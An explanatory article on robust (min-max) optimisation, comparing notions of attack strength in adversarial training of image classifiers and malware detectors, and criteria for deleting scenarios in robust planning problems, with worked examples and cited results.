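# When defending against the worst-case adversary also defends against weaker ones

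## What does it mean for one attack to be stronger than another?

Robust optimisation is a way of deciding under uncertainty by choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The idea goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, and much of the work on protecting machine-learning models from people who tamper with their inputs is now based on it. One shortcut is to prepare only for the strongest attack, since whatever stops it should also stop the rest. Whether this works depends on what "strongest" means. Researchers use the word in at least three senses, and in practice the strongest attack in one sense may not be the strongest in another.

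A cyclist buying a lock faces a small version of the problem. The lock is the defence, which is the general name for whatever the defender gets to choose (elsewhere it might be the parameters of a model, or a statistical test). Thieves carry different tools, and the loss is the chance that the bicycle disappears. Here are some invented figures, in per cent:

| Lock | Short bolt cutters | Long bolt cutters | Lock picks | Long cutters and picks | Worst case |
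|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable, good cylinder | 80 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Medium chain, fair cylinder | 20 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Heavy chain, cheap cylinder | 5 | 15 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The last column gives each lock's worst-case loss, the largest loss that any thief on the list can cause. Robust optimisation means choosing the lock with the smallest worst-case loss, so the cyclist buys the medium chain, even though for each of the three single-tool thieves some other lock gives a smaller loss. If $L(d,a)$ is the loss when defence $d$ meets attack $a$, the cyclist has solved $\min_d \max_a L(d,a)$, which is called a min–max problem.

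An image classifier is a program that takes in the colour values of a picture and puts out a label such as "cat". Changes too small for a person to notice can make it put out the wrong label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the task of resisting such changes as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

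Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters (the defence), $x$ for a picture, $y$ for its correct label and $\delta$ for the change the attacker adds. The attack set $S$ contains the changes the attacker may make to each picture. In their experiments it holds every change that moves no colour value by more than a fixed budget $\varepsilon$. The loss $L$ grows as the classifier gives the correct label less probability, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over pictures. The attacker chooses $\delta$ in the inner maximum, and the defender chooses $\theta$ in the outer minimum.

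The cyclist can read the worst case off a table. For a classifier, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out, the worst-case loss is usually intractable to compute exactly. Researchers approximate it with an attack algorithm, a procedure that searches the attack set for a damaging change and may miss the worst one. The standard choice is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at a random point in the attack set, computes the gradient (the direction in which a small change to the picture raises the loss fastest), takes a step, moves back to the nearest allowed point if the step went too far, and repeats:

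$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ the move back. Whatever loss PGD reaches is a lower bound on the true worst case. Sometimes nobody can even write the attack set down. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) gives the example of all images that the human eye cannot tell apart from the original, a set for which only approximate attackers exist.

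In adversarial training, the defender takes a batch of pictures at each step, runs an attack algorithm on them against the current model, and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked versions. This changes the model, so the defender computes new attacks for the next step. Updating the attacks seems to matter. In *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) reviewed earlier defences that had trained against a fixed set of attacks. They found that these defences had gained only a little robustness, and suspected that the models had overfitted to the set.

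### Greatest and maximal attacks

Attack A uniformly dominates attack B if A causes at least as much loss as B against every available defence. We can check this by comparing two columns of the table row by row. The long cutters dominate the short ones (90 against 80, 60 against 20, 15 against 5). The long cutters and the picks are incomparable, meaning neither dominates the other, because the cutters cause more loss against the cable and the picks cause more against the heavy chain.

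In a diagram of the four thieves, the thief with both tools is at the top. Lines run down from there to the thief with long cutters and the thief with picks, and another line runs down from the thief with long cutters to the one with short cutters. Each thief dominates any thief who can be reached by following a path downward. No such path connects the thief with picks to either thief who has only cutters.

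The thief with both tools, at the top of the diagram, is the greatest attack, meaning that it dominates every other attack in the family. If no thief in town carries both tools, the long cutters and the picks each have nothing above them. Each is then a maximal attack, one that no other attack in the family strictly dominates (A strictly dominates B when A dominates B and B does not dominate A). Neither dominates the other, so the family has no greatest attack. A cyclist who mistakes the long cutters for the greatest attack buys the heavy chain and expects a 15% chance of theft, but faces a 70% chance from the thief with the picks.

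Dominance also depends on which defences are available. If the shop stops selling the heavy chain, only the first two rows remain, and the long cutters do more damage than the picks in both. Removing a defence has made two incomparable attacks comparable. Conversely, adding a single defence can leave a family of attacks without a greatest one. For a neural network, the available defences are all the settings its parameters can take, so uniform dominance is a hard condition to meet.

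In the shop with two locks, the thief with both tools and the thief with only long cutters cause identical losses, 90 and 60, so each dominates the other even though they are different thieves. Such ties between distinct things cannot occur in a partial order, so uniform dominance is strictly a preorder, meaning that everything dominates itself, and if A dominates B and B dominates C, then A dominates C. Because ties are possible, a family can have several greatest attacks, all equally damaging.

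### Three orders that share a name

An attack on a classifier consists of an attack set and a way of choosing from it, so two attacks can be compared in three ways.

The simplest way to rank attacks is by the changes they allow. Attack A ranks above attack B if, for every input, A's attack set contains B's. For example, an attacker who may shift each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255 ranks above one who may shift it by up to 4. Many pairs of attacks can't be ranked this way because neither set contains the other. Two common attack sets for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, are such a pair. Each picture has 3,072 colour values, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The first set limits the change in every value to 8/255, and the second limits the length of the whole change, measured as a straight-line distance, to 0.5. Shifting every value by 8/255 gives a length of about 1.74,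 so the first set allows it but the second doesn't. The second set allows a shift of 0.4 in a single value, which far exceeds the first set's limit.

The next comparison is uniform dominance, where one attack is stronger than another if it causes at least as much loss against every available defence. The last is measured success, where the stronger attack is the one that does more damage when both are run against the same fixed model.

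Containment implies dominance if both attackers search perfectly, that is, if each finds the most damaging allowed change for each input separately. The argument is short. Pick any defence $\theta$ and any input $x$. B's most damaging change lies in B's attack set, so it also lies in A's, and

$$\max_{\delta\in S_A(x)}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\ \ge\ \max_{\delta\in S_B(x)}L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

The inequality holds for every input, so it also holds on average over inputs. It also holds for every $\theta$, as dominance requires. Dominance implies greater measured success because the model being tested is one of the available defences.

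Both steps have conditions that real experiments break, the most important being perfect search. Carlini and colleagues describe defences that distort the gradients an attack algorithm follows. PGD then fails, yet the damaging changes are all still in the attack set, and an attacker who only queries the model for labels may find them. A poor search of a large set can therefore do less damage than a good search of a small one. The second step requires the experiment to use the same loss as the dominance claim, and enough inputs that chance does not reverse the result. The choice of loss mattered when Mummadi and colleagues looked for one change that would fool a classifier on many pictures. The usual training loss has no upper limit, so their search tended to pick changes that made the model extremely wrong on a few pictures and left it correct on others. Such changes can raise the average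 loss while causing fewer mistakes, so the researchers capped the loss per picture.

The converse of each implication is false. One attack can dominate another without containing it. Suppose every available classifier first converts pictures to greyscale. One attacker may change hues as long as the grey values stay the same, and another may change the brightness by one level or leave it alone. The hue attacker can't damage any of these classifiers, so the brightness attacker dominates, though neither attack set contains the other. An attack can also have higher measured success than another without dominating it. In the lock table, the long cutters beat the picks by 80 points against the cable but lose to them by 55 against the heavy chain.

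The same reversal occurs between real attack algorithms. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, scored attacks by how near each came to the best result of a pool of attacks, picture by picture and over a range of budgets, with 100% meaning that it matched the pool. They compared AutoAttack, the fixed battery of four attacks that a leading public benchmark uses, with their own ensemble. With a limit on the sum of all changes to a picture, their ensemble scored 99.20% and AutoAttack 93.61% against one CIFAR-10 model. Against another, the ensemble scored 98.86% and AutoAttack 99.32%, even though that model was among those they had tuned the ensemble on. This single reversal is weak evidence, because the gap is less than half a point and they had to interpolate AutoAttack's score from about ten budgets. But with a limit on each colour value separately, AutoAttack also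 scored higher against 3 of the 13 models that they had held back from tuning.

Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) searched more directly for a greatest attack in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*. They split well-known attack algorithms into interchangeable pieces, such as loss functions, step rules and random starts, and recombined them into 576 attacks, 568 of them largely unexplored. They called an attack optimal for a given threat model (what the attacker wants, knows and can do) if it lowered accuracy at least as much as every other attack at every budget. None of the 576 qualified, and the rankings changed with the dataset, the threat model and whether the target had been adversarially trained.

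Even against one model, the ranking of attacks can depend on how strength is measured. On pictures of handwritten digits, two of the older attacks, DeepFool and FAB, cut accuracy steeply with almost no budget. But neither got accuracy below 1%, so the two placed 136th and 137th out of 192 when Sheatsley and colleagues ranked attacks by the budget needed to do so.

All 192 of those attacks work under the same kind of limit on the size of a change, so at an equal budget they allow the same changes and differ only in how well they search. A perfect search of that shared attack set would do at least as well as every one of them. A greatest attack therefore exists in theory for a single attack set, but the experiments show that no algorithm in the collection attains it.

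Some authors also order attackers by what they know. *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker of malware detectors by five scores, one each for knowledge of the training data, the defence technique, the features, the learning algorithm and the detector's responses. A "black-box" attacker scores zero on all five, and a "white-box" attacker scores one on all five. An attacker who knows only the training data and one who knows only the features cannot be ranked against each other. More knowledge never hurts a perfect attacker, who can ignore it, so Carlini and colleagues treat robustness to white-box attackers as implying robustness to black-box ones, but not the reverse.

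### The universal attack set

When a family has no greatest attack, a defender can still make up an attacker who dominates them all. For each input $x$, pool the changes allowed to any attacker in the family:

$$U(x)=\bigcup_k S_k(x).$$

We call this the universal attack set. The phrase has no settled use in the literature, so this definition is our own, and "universal" already has an established meaning in this field. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021), *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) all use it for a single perturbation that fools a model on most images. In an example from the 2019 review, one such perturbation misled a well-known classifier on 85.4% of test pictures. Mądry and colleagues use the word differently, calling PGD a "universal"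 adversary because they conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

A universal perturbation, one fixed change applied to all inputs, is a weaker attack than choosing a change for each input. Mummadi and colleagues prove this by noting that an attacker who can tailor the change to each picture could also use the same change every time, so tailoring never does less damage. If making no change is also allowed, the best fixed change does at least as much damage as no attack. Fixed changes still matter in practice. For example, an adversary who puts a semi-transparent sticker on a camera adds the same pattern to every picture it takes.

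At the opposite extreme, the universal attack set contains every attacker's own set, so a perfect search of it dominates every attacker in the family. It can also do more damage than any of them. Suppose one attacker can fool a classifier only on the first of two pictures, and another only on the second. Each causes a 50% error rate, but an attacker with the pooled set picks the right change for each picture and causes a 100% error rate. That attacker may not belong to the family.

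## Why does a defence against the strongest attack cover the weaker ones?

Suppose one thief in town does carry both long cutters and picks. His column in the lock table is identical to the worst-case column. A cyclist who plans only for him therefore buys the same lock as one who considers all four thieves, and can be sure that none of the others has better odds against it. These two results, one about which lock to buy and the other about a lock already on the bicycle, have separate proofs and need slightly different assumptions.

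Write $L_A(\theta)$ for the loss of defence $\theta$ under attack A, and $W(\theta)$ for its worst-case loss over the family of attacks.

The guarantee transfers. If A dominates B and $L_A(\theta)\le t$, then $L_B(\theta)\le t$. Dominance means that B never causes more loss than A, so

$$L_B(\theta)\ \le\ L_A(\theta)\ \le\ t.$$

The medium chain limits the thief with both tools to 60, so it limits every weaker thief to 60 at most. But the cyclist can't infer a limit on the thief with both tools from the fact that the same chain limits the thief with picks to 20.

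The problem also reduces. If A is the greatest attack in the family, then minimising $L_A$ is the same problem as minimising $W$. To prove it, fix any defence $\theta$. A belongs to the family, so the worst case is at least as bad as A, and $W(\theta)\ge L_A(\theta)$. A also dominates every other attack, so no attack in the family causes more than $L_A(\theta)$, and $W(\theta)\le L_A(\theta)$. The two are equal at every $\theta$, so they have the same minimum, and the same defences attain it:

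$$\min_\theta W(\theta)=\min_\theta L_A(\theta).$$

The maximum over attackers is gone, but for an image classifier $L_A$ still contains a maximum, because A has to search its own attack set for the most damaging change to each picture.

### A classifier small enough to work by hand

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products and a constant $b$, and gives the label $+1$ if the total is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. The margin $y(w\cdot x+b)$ is positive when the label is correct. Suppose an attacker may shift every coordinate of the input by up to $e$. Shifting coordinate $i$ by $e$ in the harmful direction lowers the margin by $e|w_i|$, and the coordinates do not interact, so the attacker does best by shifting all of them as far as possible. The margin that remains is

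$$y(w\cdot x+b)-e\lVert w\rVert_1,$$

where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. With $w=(2,-1)$, $x=(1,0.5)$, $b=0$ and $y=1$, the margin starts at 1.5 and falls by 3 for each unit of $e$:

| Budget $e$ | Most damaging input | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.9, 0.6) | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | (0.7, 0.8) | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | (0.4, 1.1) | −0.3 |

For any loss that falls as the margin rises, an attacker with budget 0.3 can cause at least as much loss as one with budget 0.1, whatever the weights are. A defender who has checked that the margin is 0.6 at $e=0.3$ therefore knows that it is at least 0.6 at $e=0.1$. The check also covers an attacker who may shift only one coordinate by 0.3 (which leaves a margin of 0.9) and one who may move the input a straight-line distance of 0.3 (about 0.83). It doesn't cover an attacker with budget 0.6, because the label flips once $e$ passes 0.5.

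To illustrate the reduction, suppose there is a second classifier with weights $(1,0)$, which ignores the second coordinate. Its margin is $1-e$, which is 0.9 at budget 0.1 and 0.7 at budget 0.3. A defender who faces both budgets only needs to compare the classifiers at 0.3, and picks the second because its margin is larger there (0.7 against 0.6). The first would have been better against the weaker attacker (1.2 against 0.9), and a later section covers this trade-off.

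With many training points, the problem can be restated without an attacker. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) proves that, for data a linear classifier can separate, finding the classifier that withstands the largest budget on every point is the same as finding the smallest weights that keep every unattacked margin above a fixed level. For shifts in each coordinate, the size of the weights is the sum of their absolute values, which also appears in the margin formula.

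Neural networks have no such formula, but the linear case suggests an attack on them called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Cao, Rizk and colleagues (2023) derive it in *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* by replacing the loss near $x$ with its linear approximation. The most damaging change to each coordinate is then $e$ times the sign of the gradient in that coordinate. FGSM is exact when the score is linear, and it takes one step, whereas PGD takes many.

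Robustness does seem to transfer to smaller budgets in networks. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD with budgets below the one they had trained for, their networks were at least as accurate as at the training budget.

### What the proof needs

The argument rests on four conditions:

- The family contains a greatest attack.
- The order of attacks holds for every available defence, including those the defender has not tried yet.
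- The loss under the greatest attack is the exact worst case over its attack set.
- One loss measures the damage of every attack.

If no single attack is the strongest against every defence, no one column of the table can replace the worst-case column, so the defender has to train on several attacks or on their union.

The condition about every defence is easy to overlook, because a defender usually has one model at hand and ranks the attacks against that. Here are some invented losses for three defences:

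| Defence | Attack A | Attack B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| D2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| D3 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The defender starts with D1, finds that A does more than twice the damage of B, and trains on A alone. Training picks D2, which has the smallest loss under A. But D2 has a worst-case loss of 0.7, which occurs under B. The robust choice is D3, with a worst-case loss of 0.35. Recomputing the attacks during training would not have helped, because the losses in the row for D2 already include each attacker's adaptation to D2. Training on B alone would have led to D3, even though B looked like the weaker attack.

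Li and colleagues conclude from their survey of malware detection that adversarial training works only as well as the defender can identify the most powerful attack. But the table shows that a defender can correctly identify the most powerful attack against the current model and still train on the wrong one.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found a similar reversal in Inception v3, a classifier of photographs. One attack took a single gradient step on the target model itself, towards the label that the model considered least likely. The other computed the same kind of change on a different model, Inception v4, and reused it against the target. These were the error rates at the same budget:

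| Target | Step computed on the target | Step computed on Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Inception v3 | 69.6% | 43.8% |
| Inception v3 after training on one-step attacks | 26.6% | 36.3% |

Both error rates fell, unlike in the invented table, so the training also helped somewhat against the borrowed changes. But testing the trained model only with the attack used in its training would have underestimated its error by almost ten points.

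Training can lower the loss under a one-step attack in two ways. The model can become correct on all the allowed changes, or its loss can become so sharply curved around each picture that a single gradient gives the attacker no useful direction. Tramèr and colleagues found signs of the second. The average agreement between the directions of the one-step and multi-step changes (1 means the same direction, 0 no relation) fell from 0.13 for the standard model to 0.02 for the trained one. The one-step changes also became weaker when tested on a separate model, the undefended Inception v4. Its error rate was 31.1% on changes computed on the trained model, compared with 39.2% on changes computed on the standard Inception v3.

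They therefore added perturbations computed on other, fixed models to the training data, because the model being trained cannot affect their strength. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) keeps the one-step attack but adds penalty terms to the training loss, and reports robustness to both one-step and multi-step attacks.

The attacker with access to Inception v3 could always have used the change borrowed from Inception v4, so the order could not have reversed if that attacker had searched perfectly. The third condition, the exact worst case, therefore also failed.

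*From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of an online tutorial, describes three ways of handling the maximum over changes. Gradient search, as in PGD, gives a lower bound on it. Exact combinatorial optimisation solves it. A convex relaxation, which replaces the problem with an easier one whose maximum is at least as large, gives an upper bound. If either the exact maximum $W(\theta)$ or an upper bound $U(\theta)\ge W(\theta)$ is at most $t$, then every attack in the family causes at most $t$. A lower bound of at most $t$ doesn't guarantee this, because the exact maximum may still exceed $t$.

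Adversarial training also relies on the worst case at every update. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, a classical result about functions defined as a maximum. If the loss is smooth and a single change is the most damaging, the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the parameters $\theta$ equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at that change. The trainer can therefore find the worst change, hold it fixed, and adjust the parameters. In practice, their networks are not smooth everywhere, and PGD may stop at a local maximum instead of finding the worst change. They point out that the theorem still applies if the attacker is confined to the part of the attack set where that local maximum is the highest. The update then lowers the loss under this more limited attacker, but the full attack set may contain a more damaging change.

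They also state that any most damaging change gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss, as long as the gradient of the loss at that change is not zero. This is wrong when two changes tie. Suppose one change causes a loss of $\theta$ and another a loss of $-\theta$. The worst case is $|\theta|$, and at $\theta=0$ any step that reduces one loss raises the other, and so raises the worst case. Cao and colleagues allow for ties and claim only that the gradient at a most damaging change is a subgradient of the worst-case loss, which is a weaker property.

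The argument also assumes that the same loss applies to every attacker, but attackers can have different goals. Li and colleagues describe some who try to get malicious files past a detector and others who try to make the detector unusable, for instance by causing many false alarms. If loss counts only missed malware, a detector that flags every file has zero loss even though it is what the second kind of attacker wants, so a guarantee about missed malware doesn't cover false alarms.

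The loss can also change unintentionally. Defenders care about the number of wrong labels, but gradient methods can't work with that number because it changes in jumps. The usual substitute is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) shows that an attacker who maximises cross-entropy may miss a change that would have worked. In its example, with ten labels and round numbers, one allowed change leaves the correct label with 11% probability, another label with 9% and the remaining eight with 10% each. The classifier is still right, and the cross-entropy is 2.21. A different change gives the correct label 49% and a wrong one 51%, so the classifier is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. The attacker therefore picks the harmless change,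 even with a perfect search.

Robey and colleagues conclude that replacing the error rate with cross-entropy voids all guarantees on robustness, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the underlying argument. I think "all" goes too far. When a classifier mislabels a picture, it gives the correct label a probability of at most 50%, so the cross-entropy is at least $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. If the exact worst-case cross-entropy for a picture is below 0.69, no allowed change can fool the classifier on it. Averaged over pictures, the worst-case error rate is at most the average worst-case cross-entropy divided by 0.69, so an average of 0.07 limits errors to about 10%, while an average of 0.7 gives no limit. Small worst-case losses therefore do provide the guarantee that Mądry and colleagues claim. But a high cross-entropy doesn't imply a successful attack, so training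 on changes that produce high cross-entropy isn't guaranteed to reduce errors.

Robey and colleagues propose that the attacker should maximise the score of a wrong label minus the score of the correct one, searching separately for each wrong label. A positive difference means the model has misclassified the picture, and if the true maximum is zero or below, no misclassification exists. The defender still minimises cross-entropy on the changes the attacker finds. On CIFAR-10 their attack matched AutoAttack, and the trained models were about as robust as those from standard adversarial training. The mismatch may therefore matter less in practice than the example suggests, though they report that their method avoided robust overfitting, in which robustness on new pictures declines as training continues.

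### When the training attack is nearly the strongest

Exact dominance is a lot to ask of a real attack, so it helps to know what happens when A falls slightly short. Let $d$ now stand for a gap between losses. Suppose A belongs to the family and its loss is never more than $d$ below the worst-case loss, whatever the defence. Let $\theta_A$ be the defence that is best against A, and $\theta^*$ the one with the smallest worst-case loss. Then

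$$W(\theta_A)\ \le\ L_A(\theta_A)+d\ \le\ L_A(\theta^*)+d\ \le\ W(\theta^*)+d.$$

The first step is the assumption about the gap. The second holds because no defence has a smaller loss under A than $\theta_A$ does, and the third because A can't do more damage than the worst case. So training on A alone gives a worst-case loss within $d$ of the optimum. A similar bound holds for an attack that always causes at least a fixed fraction of the worst-case loss, except that the error multiplies the optimum instead of adding to it.

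In the table of three defences, A falls short of the worst case by 0 against D1, by 0.6 against D2 and by 0.05 against D3. So $d=0.6$, and the bound allows D2 a worst case of up to $0.35+0.6=0.95$, though its actual worst case is 0.7. D1, the worst defence in the table, has a worst case of 0.9. The bound is useless with a gap this large, because any of the three defences would satisfy it.

The bound can't be tightened in general. Suppose one defence has a loss of 0 under attack A and 0.6 under attack B, and another has a loss of 0.01 under both. Training on A selects the first defence, whose worst-case loss is 0.59 above the optimum.

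Gaps this large occur in real networks. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM and measured 90.9% accuracy under FGSM, higher than the 87.4% on unmodified images. They suspect that FGSM produces such a restricted set of changes that the network can overfit to them. Under PGD with the same budget, accuracy was 0.0%. The error rate under FGSM was therefore 90.9 points below the worst case, and a bound that allows that much excess error rules out almost nothing. When they trained the same architecture on seven-step PGD, accuracy was 47.1% under that attack and 43.7% under twenty-step PGD, so the error rate under the training attack was at least 3.4 points below the worst case.

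The proof uses the gap only at $\theta_A$, so a defender can train first and then measure the gap on the trained model alone. If the training attack is still the most damaging one against that model, the gap is zero and the model is a robust optimum, even if the attacks rank differently against other models. In the table of three defences, training on B picks D3. B is still the stronger attack against D3, which is enough to prove that D3 has the smallest worst case.

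However, measuring the gap with a stronger attack gives only a lower bound. On handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues found that accuracy was 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 random starts. The gap is therefore at least 3.9 points, but it could be larger. An upper bound $U$ on the worst-case loss would limit the gap to at most $U(\theta_A)-L_A(\theta_A)$.

All of this assumes that training finds the best defence against A. If training stops at a loss $\eta$ above the minimum, the bound becomes $d+\eta$. Cao and colleagues analyse this kind of error for a network of learners that train together. When the loss is strongly convex in the parameters (shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point), their algorithms end up near the best parameters, with one error proportional to the step size and another to the largest attack budget. The second error comes from approximating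 the worst change, and disappears if the learners can compute that change exactly. Neural networks don't have such a loss. For them, the analysis shows only that training gets close to an approximately stationary point, where small adjustments no longer help much, and this puts no limit on $\eta$.

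## When can a whole set of scenarios be replaced by its worst members?

A bakery needs one tonne of flour and can split its order between two mills. It has to commit to the split before it knows the prices. Write $x=(x_1,x_2)$ for the amounts it orders and $c=(c_1,c_2)$ for the prices, so that the bill is $c\cdot x=c_1x_1+c_2x_2$. A scenario is one possible list of prices, and the uncertainty set $U$ contains all the scenarios that the bakery thinks possible. In the terms used so far, the order is the defence, a scenario is an attack, and the bill is the loss. The robust order solves

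$$\min_{x}\ \max_{c\in U}\ c\cdot x.$$

Suppose each price can lie anywhere between 1 and 4, whatever the other mill charges. Then the scenario $u=(4,4)$ is the greatest attack. No price exceeds its upper limit and no amount is negative, so $c_ix_i\le u_ix_i$ for each mill, and summing gives $c\cdot x\le u\cdot x$ for every order. Since $u$ is a possible scenario, the worst-case bill equals $u\cdot x$. The bakery can therefore plan for the upper limits and ignore the other scenarios. As Henke notes in *The Robust Bilevel Selection Problem* (2024), optimisers can usually eliminate this kind of uncertainty, so it makes the problem no harder.

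The argument works only if amounts are never negative. A trader who buys a tonne from one mill and sells a tonne to the other has $x=(1,-1)$, which costs 0 at prices (4,4) but 3 at prices (4,1). The same problem arose with the linear classifier in the previous section. Its weights could be positive or negative, so the most damaging shift of the input depended on the classifier.

The prices also have to vary independently. If a good harvest for one mill means a bad one for the other, the two mills may never charge 4 at the same time. The scenario (4,4) still gives an upper bound on every bill, but that bound may be higher than any bill the bakery could receive.

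### Scenarios that dominate only together

Suppose that only three scenarios are possible (the superscripts are labels, not powers):

| Scenario | All from mill 1 | Half from each | All from mill 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c^1=(4,1)$ | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| $c^2=(1,4)$ | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| $c^3=(2,2)$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Worst case | 4 | 2.5 | 4 |

Neither $c^1$ nor $c^2$ dominates $c^3$, because each is cheaper than $c^3$ for one of the undivided orders. But for every non-negative order, either $c^1$ or $c^2$ costs at least as much as $c^3$. The bills under $c^1$ and $c^2$ average $2.5(x_1+x_2)$, the bill under $c^3$ is $2(x_1+x_2)$, and the larger of two numbers is at least their average. The bakery can therefore delete $c^3$ without changing any worst-case bill.

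The bakery can't drop either of the two remaining scenarios. It could replace all three with an invented scenario, (4,4), which dominates them, but this raises the worst-case bill for the even split from 2.5 to 4, a factor of 1.6. Every split costs 4 at those prices, so the bakery would also no longer see a reason to split. If a third mill offered a fixed price of 3, a bakery planning for (4,4) would accept, although an even split between the first two mills would have cost at most 2.5.

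### Four criteria for deleting scenarios

Fairbrother, Goerigk and Khosravi (2024), in *Problem-Driven Scenario Reduction and Scenario Approximation for Robust Optimization*, study which scenarios a planner can delete in general. Let $X$ be the set of available decisions, all non-negative. A kept set $U'\subseteq U$ is sufficient if it gives the same worst-case cost as $U$ for every decision in $X$. They offer four criteria, numbered (i) to (iv) in the paper, each of which guarantees this:

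| Criterion | What the kept set has to satisfy |
|---|---|
| Componentwise (i) | For each $c\in U$, some $c'\in U'$ has $c'\ge c$ in every component |
| Mixture (ii) | For each $c\in U$ and each $\alpha\ge0$, some $c'\in U'$ has $\alpha\cdot c'\ge\alpha\cdot c$ |
| Uniform (iii) | For each $c\in U$, some $c'\in U'$ has $x\cdot c'\ge x\cdot c$ for every $x\in X$ |
| Decision by decision (iv) | For each $c\in U$ and each $x\in X$, some $c'\in U'$ has $x\cdot c'\ge x\cdot c$ |

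(The paper prints a strict inequality in the uniform criterion. No set could meet that, because nothing costs more than the worst scenario, and the proofs use $\ge$.)

The uniform criterion is the uniform dominance of the earlier sections, applied to each deleted scenario in turn. One kept scenario has to stand in for $c$ whatever the planner decides. The componentwise criterion asks for the same thing, but as if every non-negative decision were available. Under the other two criteria the stand-in may change with the decision, as it did when $c^1$ and $c^2$ took turns to cover $c^3$. These implications hold:

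$$\text{componentwise}\Rightarrow\text{mixture}\Rightarrow\text{decision by decision},$$
$$\text{componentwise}\Rightarrow\text{uniform}\Rightarrow\text{decision by decision}.$$

None of them runs backwards, and neither the mixture criterion nor the uniform criterion implies the other. The flour prices provide counterexamples:

- If every split is available, keeping $c^1$ and $c^2$ meets the mixture criterion. It fails the componentwise and uniform criteria, because neither scenario covers $c^3$ on its own.
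- Suppose the bakery has to buy at least half its flour from mill 1. Its bill is then at least 2.5 under $c^1$, at most 2.5 under $c^2$, and 2 under $c^3$. Keeping $c^1$ alone meets the uniform criterion. It fails the mixture criterion, which also considers an order placed entirely with mill 2, although the bakery can't place one.
- Suppose instead that the bakery has to order everything from one mill, and change $c^3$ to (3,3). Either order has a worst case of 4 with or without $c^3$, so $c^1$ and $c^2$ are enough decision by decision. They fail the mixture criterion, because an even split would cost 3 under the new $c^3$ and only 2.5 under the others. They also fail the uniform criterion.

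The decision-by-decision criterion is both necessary and sufficient, because it restates what it means for the worst-case costs to agree. A deletion can fail any of the other three criteria and still be harmless.

A planner might settle for less, and ask only that the reduced problem has the same best decision at the same worst-case cost. Fairbrother and colleagues show why this is too weak to be useful. Take a problem in which the planner selects whole items, all costs are positive, and a single selection is best, with worst-case cost $v$. Now invent one scenario that spreads $v$ evenly over the selected items and prices every other item at $v+1$. This scenario alone leads to the right selection, but to write it down the planner must already have solved the original problem. (Least favourable distributions, which a later section covers, are single opponents that a statistician can sometimes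 find in advance.)

### How many scenarios can a planner delete?

The componentwise criterion is the easiest to apply. Comparing every pair of scenarios and deleting any that another one dominates leaves the maximal scenarios.

For the mixture criterion, Fairbrother and colleagues use von Neumann's minimax theorem, which allows them to swap the order of a maximum and a minimum. The criterion requires a kept scenario for each weighting $\alpha$. After the swap, it requires a single weighted average of kept scenarios that is at least $c$ in every component:

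$$\sum_k \mu_k c^k\ \ge\ c,\qquad \mu_k\ge0,\quad \sum_k\mu_k=1.$$

The equal-weight average of $c^1$ and $c^2$ is (2.5, 2.5), which exceeds $c^3=(2,2)$ in both components. The average does not have to be a possible scenario.

Finding the smallest set of scenarios that preserves every decision's worst-case loss is much harder. Fairbrother and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether $k$ scenarios are enough, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. In their proof, each decision selects exactly one item, and each scenario has a list of items. The loss is 1 if the selected item is on the scenario's list and 0 otherwise. Every item is on at least one list, so every decision has a worst-case loss of 1. A smaller set of scenarios preserves these losses exactly when every item is still on at least one of its lists. Finding the fewest lists that cover every item is the set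 cover problem, which is known to be hard.

To see how much the criteria remove in practice, they generated sets of 100 random scenarios for the travel times on small road networks, where the decision is a route. These are the average shares of scenarios removed, for four of the networks:

| Roads in the network | Componentwise | Mixture | Uniform | Decision by decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16.2% | 45.2% | 80.8% | 96.0% |
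| 15 | 0.4% | 10.2% | 43.2% | 91.6% |
| 24 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 10.2% | 86.6% |
| 40 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 64.4% |

Componentwise dominance almost disappears at 15 roads. The simulations draw each travel time independently, so one scenario exceeds another on all 15 roads with probability $2^{-15}$. Even with 99 other scenarios in the set, the chance that any of them dominates a given scenario is only about 0.3%. Real travel times tend to rise and fall together, so dominance is probably more common in practice.

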